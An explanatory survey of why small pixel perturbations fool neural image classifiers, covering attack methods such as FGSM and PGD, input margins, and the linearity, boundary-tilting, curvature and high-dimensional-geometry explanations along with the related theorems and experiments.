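# Why small perturbations fool neural classifiers: linearity, high dimension, overfitting and prediction uncertainty

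## Small perturbations, logits and the distance to a wrong answer

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. In the best-known cases, the attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that recognised the original labels the altered copy as something unrelated. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported this effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made near-identical copies of photographs that the image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly, and AlexNet labelled the copies "ostrich".

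Researchers have disagreed about the cause ever since. Their explanations use the same three quantities: the scores a classifier computes, the rate at which those scores change with the pixels, and the distance from an image to the nearest point with a different label.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of $d$ numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so $d = 784$. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so $d = 150{,}528$. The other common test images are photographs of roughly this size from the ImageNet collection.

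From these numbers the network computes one raw score for each class, the logit $z_i(x)$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit, which is also the class with the highest probability. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, since adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them. The most important difference is the logit gap, $\Delta_{12}$, which is the highest logit minus the second highest for one input. The top class is $e^{\Delta_{12}}$ times as probable as the runner-up, so a gap of 2 makes it about 7.4 times as probable, and a gap of 0 makes the two equally probable.

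*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines the decision boundary between two classes as the set of points where their scores are equal. The input margin of an image is the length of the smallest change that moves it across a boundary and so changes the predicted class.

### Measuring a perturbation

A perturbation $\delta$ is the list of changes that the attacker adds to the pixels. Its $\ell_2$ norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is its straight-line length. Its $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit on the $\ell_\infty$ norm lets the attacker change every pixel as long as no pixel changes by more than that limit. The perturbation size, $\varepsilon$, is the largest value of the chosen norm that an experiment allows.

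A value of $\varepsilon$ means little without the norm and the pixel scale. Some papers scale pixels from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so an $\varepsilon$ of 8 on the 0–255 scale is 0.031 on the 0–1 scale. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit image by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.1 but an $\ell_2$ norm of 2.8.

### Attacks

Most attacks use the loss $L(x, y)$, which training minimizes. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y(x)$, which is large when the network gives class $y$ a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, and one backward pass through the network computes it.

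The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss on the correct class $y$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The step towards the least likely class moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that favours $y_{LL}$, the class to which the network gives the lowest probability:

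$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y_{LL})\big)$$

ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them closely related, so an attack that only lowers the correct class's score may swap one breed of sled dog for another. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) points out that targeting the least likely class instead produces more extreme errors, such as labeling a dog an airplane.

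Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of length $\alpha$ and after each one applies a projection $\Pi$, which returns any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the edge of the permitted range:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. For each image, the final losses fell within a narrow range. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD became a common benchmark.

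All three formulas describe white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks that access. One common black-box method is to train a substitute network, attack it, and submit the resulting images to the target in the hope of fooling it too. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that one-step attacks carry over to other networks more often than many-step attacks do, even though many-step attacks are generally more effective against the network they were built on.

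Adversarial error is the accuracy on clean inputs minus the accuracy on inputs attacked at size $\varepsilon$. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried at that size. Kurakin and colleagues' standard ImageNet network labelled 78.4% of clean images correctly. A single step of $\ell_\infty$ size 2 (on the 0–255 scale) towards the least likely class cut that to 30.8%, an adversarial error of 47.6 percentage points.

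Robust accuracy measured against the strongest attack tried is always an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it. The same team also used adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to raise the loss, and generated the perturbations with one-step attacks. At size 2, the resulting network kept 73.5% accuracy against the one-step attack but only 29.1% against the many-step version.

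### Estimating the input margin

Finding the exact input margin of a deep network is hard, but a simple approximation works well for small distances. Take the predicted class, 1, and some rival class $j$. The lead of class 1 is $g(x) = z_1(x) - z_j(x)$, and the attacker wants to bring it to zero. For a small perturbation,

$$g(x + \delta) \approx g(x) + \nabla g(x) \cdot \delta$$

Suppose each pixel may move by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker reduces the lead most by moving every pixel the full $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its slope. Pixel $i$ then reduces the lead by $\varepsilon\,|\partial g/\partial x_i|$, and all pixels together reduce it by $\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert_1$, where the $\ell_1$ norm $\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute slopes. The lead reaches zero when $\varepsilon = g(x)/\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert_1$.

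Other norms work the same way. Hölder's inequality bounds the change in the lead by the norm of the perturbation times the dual norm of the gradient, where the norms $\ell_p$ and $\ell_q$ are dual if $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual. Taking the nearest rival gives the general estimate:

$$\text{input margin} \;\approx\; \min_{j \neq 1} \frac{z_1(x) - z_j(x)}{\lVert \nabla z_1(x) - \nabla z_j(x) \rVert_q}$$

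The denominator is the gradient gap, the size of the difference between the input gradients of two logits. It determines how fast a perturbation can reduce the difference between the logits themselves. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built an attack that takes the step given by this formula, recomputes the gradients, and repeats until the label changes. For a linear classifier the formula is exact, so one step is enough. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, prove that the formula is exact in the two-class case.

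The distance to a wrong answer can be short. Suppose the top class's logit is 2 higher than the runner-up's, the difference between their gradients has an $\ell_1$ norm of 400, and pixels run from 0 to 1. The estimated $\ell_\infty$ margin is then 2/400 = 0.005, or about 1.3 of 255 grey levels. Another class may be closer than the runner-up. If its logit is 3 below the top class's but the gradient difference has an $\ell_1$ norm of 1,000, its estimated distance is 0.003.

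The estimate is most reliable for the images that are easiest to attack. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) compared a linear prediction of this kind with the actual smallest successful perturbation for every MNIST test image, using an $\ell_2$ variant of FGSM. The two agreed more closely as the distance shrank. They also found that in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks below size 50 (on the 0–255 scale), the runner-up was the first class to overtake the top class, so $\Delta_{12}$ is usually the right numerator.

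### Three definitions of an adversarial example

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compares three ways that authors use the term. In what follows, $h$ is the classifier, $c$ is the true labelling, $x$ is the original input and $x'$ is the perturbed input.

- Prediction change: the classifier's label differs from its own earlier label, $h(x') \neq h(x)$.
- Error region: the classifier mislabels the new point, $h(x') \neq c(x')$.
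- Corrupted instance: the classifier's label no longer matches the true label of the original, $h(x') \neq c(x)$.

The three definitions coincide when the classifier labels the original correctly and the perturbation is too small to change the true label. Accurate image classifiers and imperceptible changes almost meet both conditions, so the definitions are nearly equivalent in practice, as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

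In theory, the three definitions can give very different results. A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, because it makes no errors. But it may have many under the other two definitions, because any image close to a true border between classes will change its label when pushed across.

Conversely, an input can be close to an error but far from a change of prediction. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that output "yes" only if every bit on a chosen list equals 1. Suppose the true rule requires 5 particular bits and the learned rule requires those 5 and 45 others. On a random input, both rules almost certainly output "no". Changing the learned rule's output requires switching on every bit on its list that is off, about 25 on average. Making the learned rule wrong takes at most 6 flips. Up to 5 flips switch on the bits in the true rule, so the true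 answer becomes "yes". If the other 45 bits are all on, one more flip switches one of them off, so the learned rule still outputs "no".

Experiments rarely use the error-region definition directly, because the perturbed points are unlabelled, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes. The input margin follows the prediction-change definition. Accuracy under attack follows the corrupted-instance definition, because it compares the classifier's output with the original label.

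### What an explanation has to cover

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their attack needed only tiny perturbations to ImageNet photographs. For the network GoogLeNet, the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length averaged 0.19% of the image's.

Random noise of the same size mostly has no effect on the predicted label. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Fawzi and colleagues later showed that where the decision boundary curves little, a random perturbation in $d$ dimensions must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the worst-case one to change the label, because only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length lies along the gradient. For ImageNet photographs, the factor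 is roughly 400. This ratio explains why random noise is mostly harmless, but not why the worst-case distance is so short.

Attacks also transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Perturbations built against a network from one half fooled a network from the other on only 5.9% of test images. When scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1, they fooled it on 43%, while noise of that size caused 2.7% errors. Models often agree on the wrong label as well. Goodfellow and colleagues built images to fool a deep network and also tested a simple linear classifier on them. When both models erred, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

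A network can be highly confident in a wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues' deep MNIST network mislabelled 89.4% of digits perturbed by FGSM at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The top two classes tie at the boundary, so confident errors must lie some way beyond it, but the extra distance can be small. In the worked example, if the scores keep changing at the same rate, increasing the perturbation from 0.005 to 0.02 puts the wrong class ahead by 6, which makes it about 400 times as probable as the right one.

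Linear models are also vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, to tell threes from sevens. FGSM perturbations of size 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a toy example in which a linear classifier can be perfectly accurate and still be vulnerable. Each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and every pixel is brighter by a tiny amount $a$ in the vertical class and darker by $a$ in the horizontal class. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels classifies all these images correctly. But its $\ell_2$ margin is $a\sqrt{d}$, which shrinks towards zero with $a$, and no other error-free linear classifier has a larger average margin.

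These facts have four competing explanations. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the logits respond almost linearly to the input, so many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in score. On the high-dimension view, the geometry of a space with very many dimensions means that nearly every point is close to a boundary or an error. On the overfitting view, networks with too much capacity and too little data or regularisation learn accidental labels for the space around their training examples. Cubuk and colleagues attribute the facts to prediction uncertainty, because the two highest logits are nearly equal on many inputs and a small perturbation reverses their order. They also find that adversarial error grows with $\varepsilon$ by much the same power law in very different networks.

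## Linearity: many small changes that add up

Digital photographs usually store each colour value in 8 bits, so they discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full brightness range. A classifier should therefore give the same label to two images that differ by less than this at every pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that even the simplest classifiers can fail to do so, because they compute a score by summing over thousands of pixels, and thousands of tiny changes can add up to enough to change the label.

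### The arithmetic of a linear score

A linear classifier multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. It predicts one class if the score $w \cdot x$ is positive and the other if it is negative. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \eta$. The slope for each value is simply its weight, so the strongest perturbation of $\ell_\infty$ size $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which makes every term push the same way:

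$$w \cdot \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w) = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 = \varepsilon m d$$

Here $m$ is the average absolute weight and $d$ is the number of input values. The $\ell_\infty$ size of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$ however large the image is, but its effect on the score grows in proportion to $d$.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If each value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, the change in the score has mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_2$. When all weights have the same magnitude $m$, the standard deviation is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{d}$.

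The difference is large even for small images. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of colour photographs, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, so $d = 3{,}072$. On the 0–1 scale, a single grey level is $\varepsilon = 1/255$. At this size, the aligned perturbation changes the score by $3{,}072\,m/255$, or about $12m$, while the random one typically changes it by $\sqrt{3{,}072}\,m/255$, or about $0.22m$. A single pixel value of average weight would have to change by about 12 times its full range to affect the score as much as the aligned perturbation does.

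### From linear models to deep networks

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep deep networks nearly linear, though not fully so, because linear units are easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even networks with S-shaped sigmoid units usually operate in the almost straight middle of the curve. If the logits of such a network respond almost linearly to the pixels, the gradient plays the role of $w$, and FGSM is the natural attack.

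The first evidence for linearity was the success of FGSM. At an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, it made a softmax classifier with no hidden layers mislabel 99.9% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images at size 0.1, after preprocessing that gave the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues also varied $\varepsilon$ for one digit and found that the ten logits changed in visibly straight segments. The labels stayed wrong over a wide range of $\varepsilon$, which counts against Szegedy and colleagues' earlier suggestion that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered through the input space, as rational numbers are scattered among the reals.

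A maxout network trained on digits with random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ at every pixel still mislabelled 86.2% of FGSM images, while a network trained on FGSM images mislabelled 17.9%. This fits the linear explanation, because random changes almost never line up with the weights. Averaging the predictions of twelve networks hardly helped either, as an attack on the whole ensemble caused a 91.1% error rate. The cause is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of individual networks.

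The linear view also predicts that strongly non-linear models should resist small perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which scores a class by how close the input lies to a learned centre. FGSM still produced 55.4% errors on MNIST, but the network's average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Attempts to build deeper models of this kind failed, because every version that was non-linear enough to resist the perturbations had a high error rate on its training data. These results do not settle whether non-linearity can make a classifier robust while keeping it accurate.

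Their account of transfer rests on the same idea. They proposed that networks trained for the same task all resemble the linear classifier that the training data would produce, so their gradients point in similar directions. A perturbation made for one network will then also fool a second if it has a positive dot product with the second network's loss gradient and is large enough. On digits that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Part of this difference reflects how often each model errs. Counting only digits that both the maxout network and the model compared with it mislabelled, agreement was 84.6% for the softmax classifier and 54.3% for the RBF network. Both rates are far above the 11% or so expected from random guessing among the nine wrong digits. The RBF network also matched the softmax classifier's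 choice 53.6% of the time, from which the researchers inferred that the RBF network's behaviour has a strong linear component. Such agreement may also arise because some digits look alike, which would lead very different classifiers to make the same mistakes.

### The score can grow too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument counts only half of the calculation. The change in the score grows with $d$, but so may the score itself. For a linear score, the input-margin formula gives a smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size

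$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\lVert w \rVert_1}$$

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a perturbation of twice this size, which negates the score. Whether the perturbation is small depends on how well the weights match the image. If they match a pattern that fills the image, $w \cdot x$ and $\lVert w \rVert_1$ both grow in proportion to $d$, so the ratio of the two stays constant. If the weights have no relation to the image, the terms of $w \cdot x$ largely cancel, so the score grows only as $\sqrt{d}$ and the ratio shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

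Tanay and Griffin tested this on handwritten threes and sevens, which they enlarged from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation and varied with a little noise. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that seeks a wide gap between the classes, at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took perturbations of $\ell_2$ length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. Multiplying the number of pixels by 51 therefore did not make the required perturbations less visible. However, enlarged digits contain no new detail, so this result may not carry over to photographs that gain fine texture at higher resolution.

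They also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. Each image had 100 × 100 pixels. The left half was random noise in both classes, while the right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images per class gave nearly zero weight to the noise and nearly equal weight to every pixel on the right, and it labelled new images perfectly. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, and a person would then be unsure which class the image belonged to. Changing each of the 5,000 pixels on the right by $\varepsilon$ moves the score by $5{,}000\,\varepsilon m$, but the scores of the two classes are $5{,}000\,m$ apart.

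This example refutes the claim that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples. It does not refute the weaker claim, which Goodfellow and colleagues also made, that a linear model *can* have them.

Tanay and Griffin also questioned whether attacks on linear MNIST classifiers are the same phenomenon as attacks on deep networks. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on threes and sevens are easy to see and look roughly like an average three minus an average seven, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet on photographs are invisible and look like noise.

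### Tilted boundaries

Their own explanation starts from the fact that images vary greatly in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. An upright wall passing through a sheet of paper can separate two groups of dots drawn on it. If the wall leans over until it is almost flat against the paper, it still meets the paper along the same line and separates the groups, but it now passes just above or below every dot. A classifier's boundary can lean in the same way along a direction in which the images barely vary, and its accuracy on real images will hardly change.

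Tanay and Griffin measured the lean by the deviation angle, which is the angle between a classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average image. In one calculation, the data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in one direction and $10^{-6}$ in another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle towards the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

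In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, regularisation, which penalises large weights, controlled the tilt. On threes and sevens, an SVM with very strong regularisation had a deviation angle of 4.8% of a right angle. With weak regularisation the angle rose to 92%, and the perturbations became faint and noise-like. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. They therefore conjectured that deep networks have adversarial examples because of a non-linear kind of tilting, which they regarded as overfitting.

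In the most extreme case, the researchers rescaled the digits so that every direction had equal variance, which magnified directions that contained almost nothing but rounding error. A linear SVM trained on the result had a test error of 1.5%, yet perturbations with a length of around $10^{-18}$ changed its labels. Linearity alone therefore does not determine the margin of an accurate classifier, which can be so large that changing the label requires repainting half the picture, or so small that numerical error could cross it.

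### Making networks more linear

The linear explanation assumes that deep networks are close to linear over the distance an attack covers. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a method to find every point along a line where a network changes from one linear piece to the next. They applied it to lines between test images and the FGSM images that fooled the network. These lines crossed many pieces, and more than lines of the same length in random directions did. The network could still be close to linear if the pieces had similar slopes, but on average the gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the way by more than 250%. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the premise of the linear explanation is false.

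The gap between one-step and many-step attacks also suggests that ordinary networks are not linear over the whole distance of an attack. If they were, extra steps would gain the attacker little. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 4 on the 0–255 scale. FGSM, which takes one step, reduced its accuracy to 38.0%, and 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 0.2%. Further training on adversarial images made the network more robust and more linear, and it then kept 61.0% accuracy against FGSM and 56.9% against PGD.

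The team measured this directly through the curvature of the loss, the rate at which its gradient changes from point to point. Adversarial training sharply reduced the curvature. To test whether this reduction was a cause of robustness or a side effect, they trained a network with a curvature penalty instead of adversarial images. Against 20-step PGD of size 8 on the 0–255 scale, accuracy was 0.0% for a standard network, 36.3% for the network with the curvature penalty, and 43.7% for an adversarially trained one. Flattening the loss alone therefore gave most of the benefit of adversarial training.

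Their theory separates the effect of curvature from the effect of slope. Let $c$ be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, $g$ the gradient of the loss, and $\nu$ its largest curvature. When the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, and the loss is approximately quadratic, the $\ell_2$ margin is

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g \rVert^2}} - 1\right)$$

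A steeper gradient and upward curvature both shorten the distance to an error. With $c = 1$ and $\lVert g \rVert = 1$, the margin is 1 if there is no curvature. It falls to 0.5 if the curvature $\nu$ is 4, or if the gradient doubles and there is still no curvature.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, used a similar split. They defined $\gamma$ as the largest error that a straight-line prediction of the loss makes anywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of the image. For any permitted perturbation $\delta$,

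$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \le |\delta \cdot \nabla L(x)| + \gamma$$

The first term on the right is at most $\varepsilon \lVert \nabla L(x) \rVert_1$, which is the sum in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. The second comes from non-linearity. Qin and colleagues trained networks to keep both terms small. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of $\ell_\infty$ size 8/255, their best network had 52.81% robust accuracy, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training of the same architecture. On ImageNet at 4/255, they reached 47% robust accuracy.

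They also found that non-linearity can hide errors without removing them, an effect called gradient masking. When they ran adversarial training with only one or two PGD steps per image, $\gamma$ was around 10. With four or more steps, it fell to around 0.1. The networks trained with one or two steps had such a non-linear loss that short attacks missed errors that stronger attacks still found nearby.

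Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented their result as the opposite of Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that networks are "too linear". The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Goodfellow and colleagues described the logits, while both penalties act on the loss. In a two-class linear classifier with score $w \cdot x$, the logits have no curvature, but the loss has a curvature of $p(1-p)\lVert w \rVert_2^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. A penalty on the curvature of the loss would therefore shrink the weights of a perfectly linear model.

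If the loss is nearly linear around an image and close to zero there, its slope must also be small. Cross-entropy can't fall below zero, so the loss can't fall steeply in any direction, and because it is nearly linear, it can't rise steeply in the opposite direction either. If $\gamma$ bounds the loss's deviation from its linear approximation near $x$, then $L(x-\delta) \ge 0$ implies $\delta \cdot \nabla L(x) \le L(x) + \gamma$. Qin and colleagues derived a bound of this kind and found that penalising $\gamma$ alone was enough to produce robustness, although adding the gradient term helped on ImageNet.

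The evidence thus counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' suggestion to look for more non-linear models, but not against their arithmetic, because the successful penalties also restrain the gradients that are dangerous according to that arithmetic. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined the network's own outputs and found up to five times fewer linear pieces around images in robustly trained networks. They left open whether fewer pieces make a network robust or merely accompany robustness.

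### Theorems about random networks

The strongest mathematical support for the linear view comes from networks with random weights, which is how training usually begins. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first general result for $\ell_2$ distance. For any fixed nonzero input $x$ and almost any choice of random weights, following the gradient changes the sign of the output within a distance of about $\lVert x \rVert/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before it.

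Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one step is enough. They studied

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1\,\psi(w_1 \cdot x) + \dots + a_k\,\psi(w_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where $k$ is the number of hidden units, $\psi$ is the activation function, each $a_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the entries of each $w_j$ are Gaussian with variance $1/d$. The input has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical pixel value has size 1.

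With high probability, the output $f(x)$ is of order 1, because the random signs cancel, and the gradient also has length of order 1. For a smooth activation, the gradient changes by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ per unit of distance, up to logarithmic factors, so the function is almost linear over a few units. A single step of constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to change the sign of the output. Since the input has length $\sqrt{d}$, the relative size of the perturbation is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. The weights here are unrelated to the image, so the score does not grow as fast with dimension as the total effect of the perturbation.

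For a CIFAR-10 image, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is 1.8%. For an ImageNet photograph it is 0.26%, the same order of magnitude as the 0.19% average measured on GoogLeNet. The theorems leave constants unspecified, so the two numbers may be close partly by luck.

Bubeck and colleagues called their result a theoretical confirmation of the linear hypothesis. With ReLU units, the result requires somewhat more hidden units than inputs, but fewer than exponentially many. For such networks, a single perturbation direction that does not depend on the image would also work, which matches the discovery of universal perturbations that fool a network on many images. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the argument to any constant depth, provided the layer widths are polynomially related. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) removes the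 restrictions on width and covers a broad range of activations.

A proof for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, came later. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) proved that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at any constant depth. The proof uses the geometry of high-dimensional rotations rather than near-linearity, and it gives no method for finding the perturbation. The distance within which it guarantees an adversarial example shrinks as the number of values at each position grows, but a colour photograph has only three.

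Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, returned to near-linearity and obtained a shorter adversarial distance of $\lVert x \rVert/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. For most inputs, a single gradient step finds a perturbation that causes an error, with a probability of at least 95% over the random weights. No result of this generality could give a much shorter distance, because changing the sign of even a random linear classifier's output takes a perturbation of about that length. The theorem assumes constant depth and a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU. It also requires the number of channels (values at each position) to exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions and not to grow much between layers, whereas ordinary image networks start with three colour channels and widen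 to dozens in the first layer.

None of these theorems covers the deep trained networks that prompted the debate. A random network has not been trained, so the results concern only changes in its predictions. Training can alter the size of both the output and the gradient. Adversarial training shows that some choices of weights increase the margin, so a theorem about trained networks must specify the training method. Daniely reports that Vardi et al. and Melamed et al. have proved that adversarial examples exist in trained networks of depth two.

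The evidence for deeper trained networks is only experimental. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, with each MNIST image scaled to a length of 28, which makes $\lVert x \rVert/\sqrt{d}$ equal to 1. For most of 1,000 sampled digits, gradient descent found a change a few units long that fooled the networks.

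## High-dimensional inputs: when every point is near a boundary

In the theorems about random networks, the relative change needed to flip the output shrinks as the number of input values grows. A medium-sized photograph has more than 100,000 values, so several researchers have proposed that high dimension itself makes classifiers vulnerable. There are two different arguments for this. The first is about the geometry of high-dimensional space and applies to every classifier. The second is specific to neural networks, whose gradients tend to grow with the size of the image.

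### Concentration of measure

If the northern hemisphere of a globe is painted red, a traveller who can walk up to 10 degrees of latitude can reach red paint from 59% of the surface, made up of the red half and a strip below the equator. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, the same traveller can reach it from more than 99.9% of the surface.

A point's latitude depends on a single coordinate, its height above the equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. A typical point therefore lies within 3 degrees of the equator, no matter which point is the north pole.

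Painting a different half of the sphere would not keep travellers further from the paint. A classical theorem, the isoperimetric inequality, shows that a hemisphere is already the best choice for that purpose. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use it in the following form. If the paint covers at least half of a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the share of the surface within walking distance $\varepsilon$ of it is at least

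$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

This effect is called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to any set of substantial volume. If the red region stands for every label except one, nearly every input with the remaining label is close to an input with a different label.

The same geometry makes most random noise harmless, because almost none of it points towards the nearest boundary. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove that near a flat boundary, the chance that a random perturbation crosses it falls exponentially with dimension. They also attacked a standard ImageNet network, ResNet-50, and succeeded on 94.2% of test images. For each of these images, they tried 2,000 random perturbations, up to ten times as long as the smallest successful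 attack. At least one random perturbation fooled the network on only 2.5% of these images.

### Errors on two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, tested the geometric argument on a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on. A perfect classifier exists because a point's distance from the centre determines which sphere it is on.

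The team trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD from random points, returning each step to the surface of the same sphere so that the true label could not change. On the inner sphere, the attack reached misclassified points at an average $\ell_2$ distance of 0.18 from the starting points, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the team repeated the training in 10 to 90 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

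Their theorem links the error rate to the distance. If a classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The arrangement that keeps errors furthest from other points is a single cap around a pole, and in high dimensions even a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost to the equator. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives 0.21. Making the classifier 10,000 times more accurate only doubles the distance.

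The researchers compared this limit with results from 60 networks, trained using three designs and five sizes of training set. The largest network had eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum. On this problem, a defence that pushed errors much further away would also have to make them rarer.

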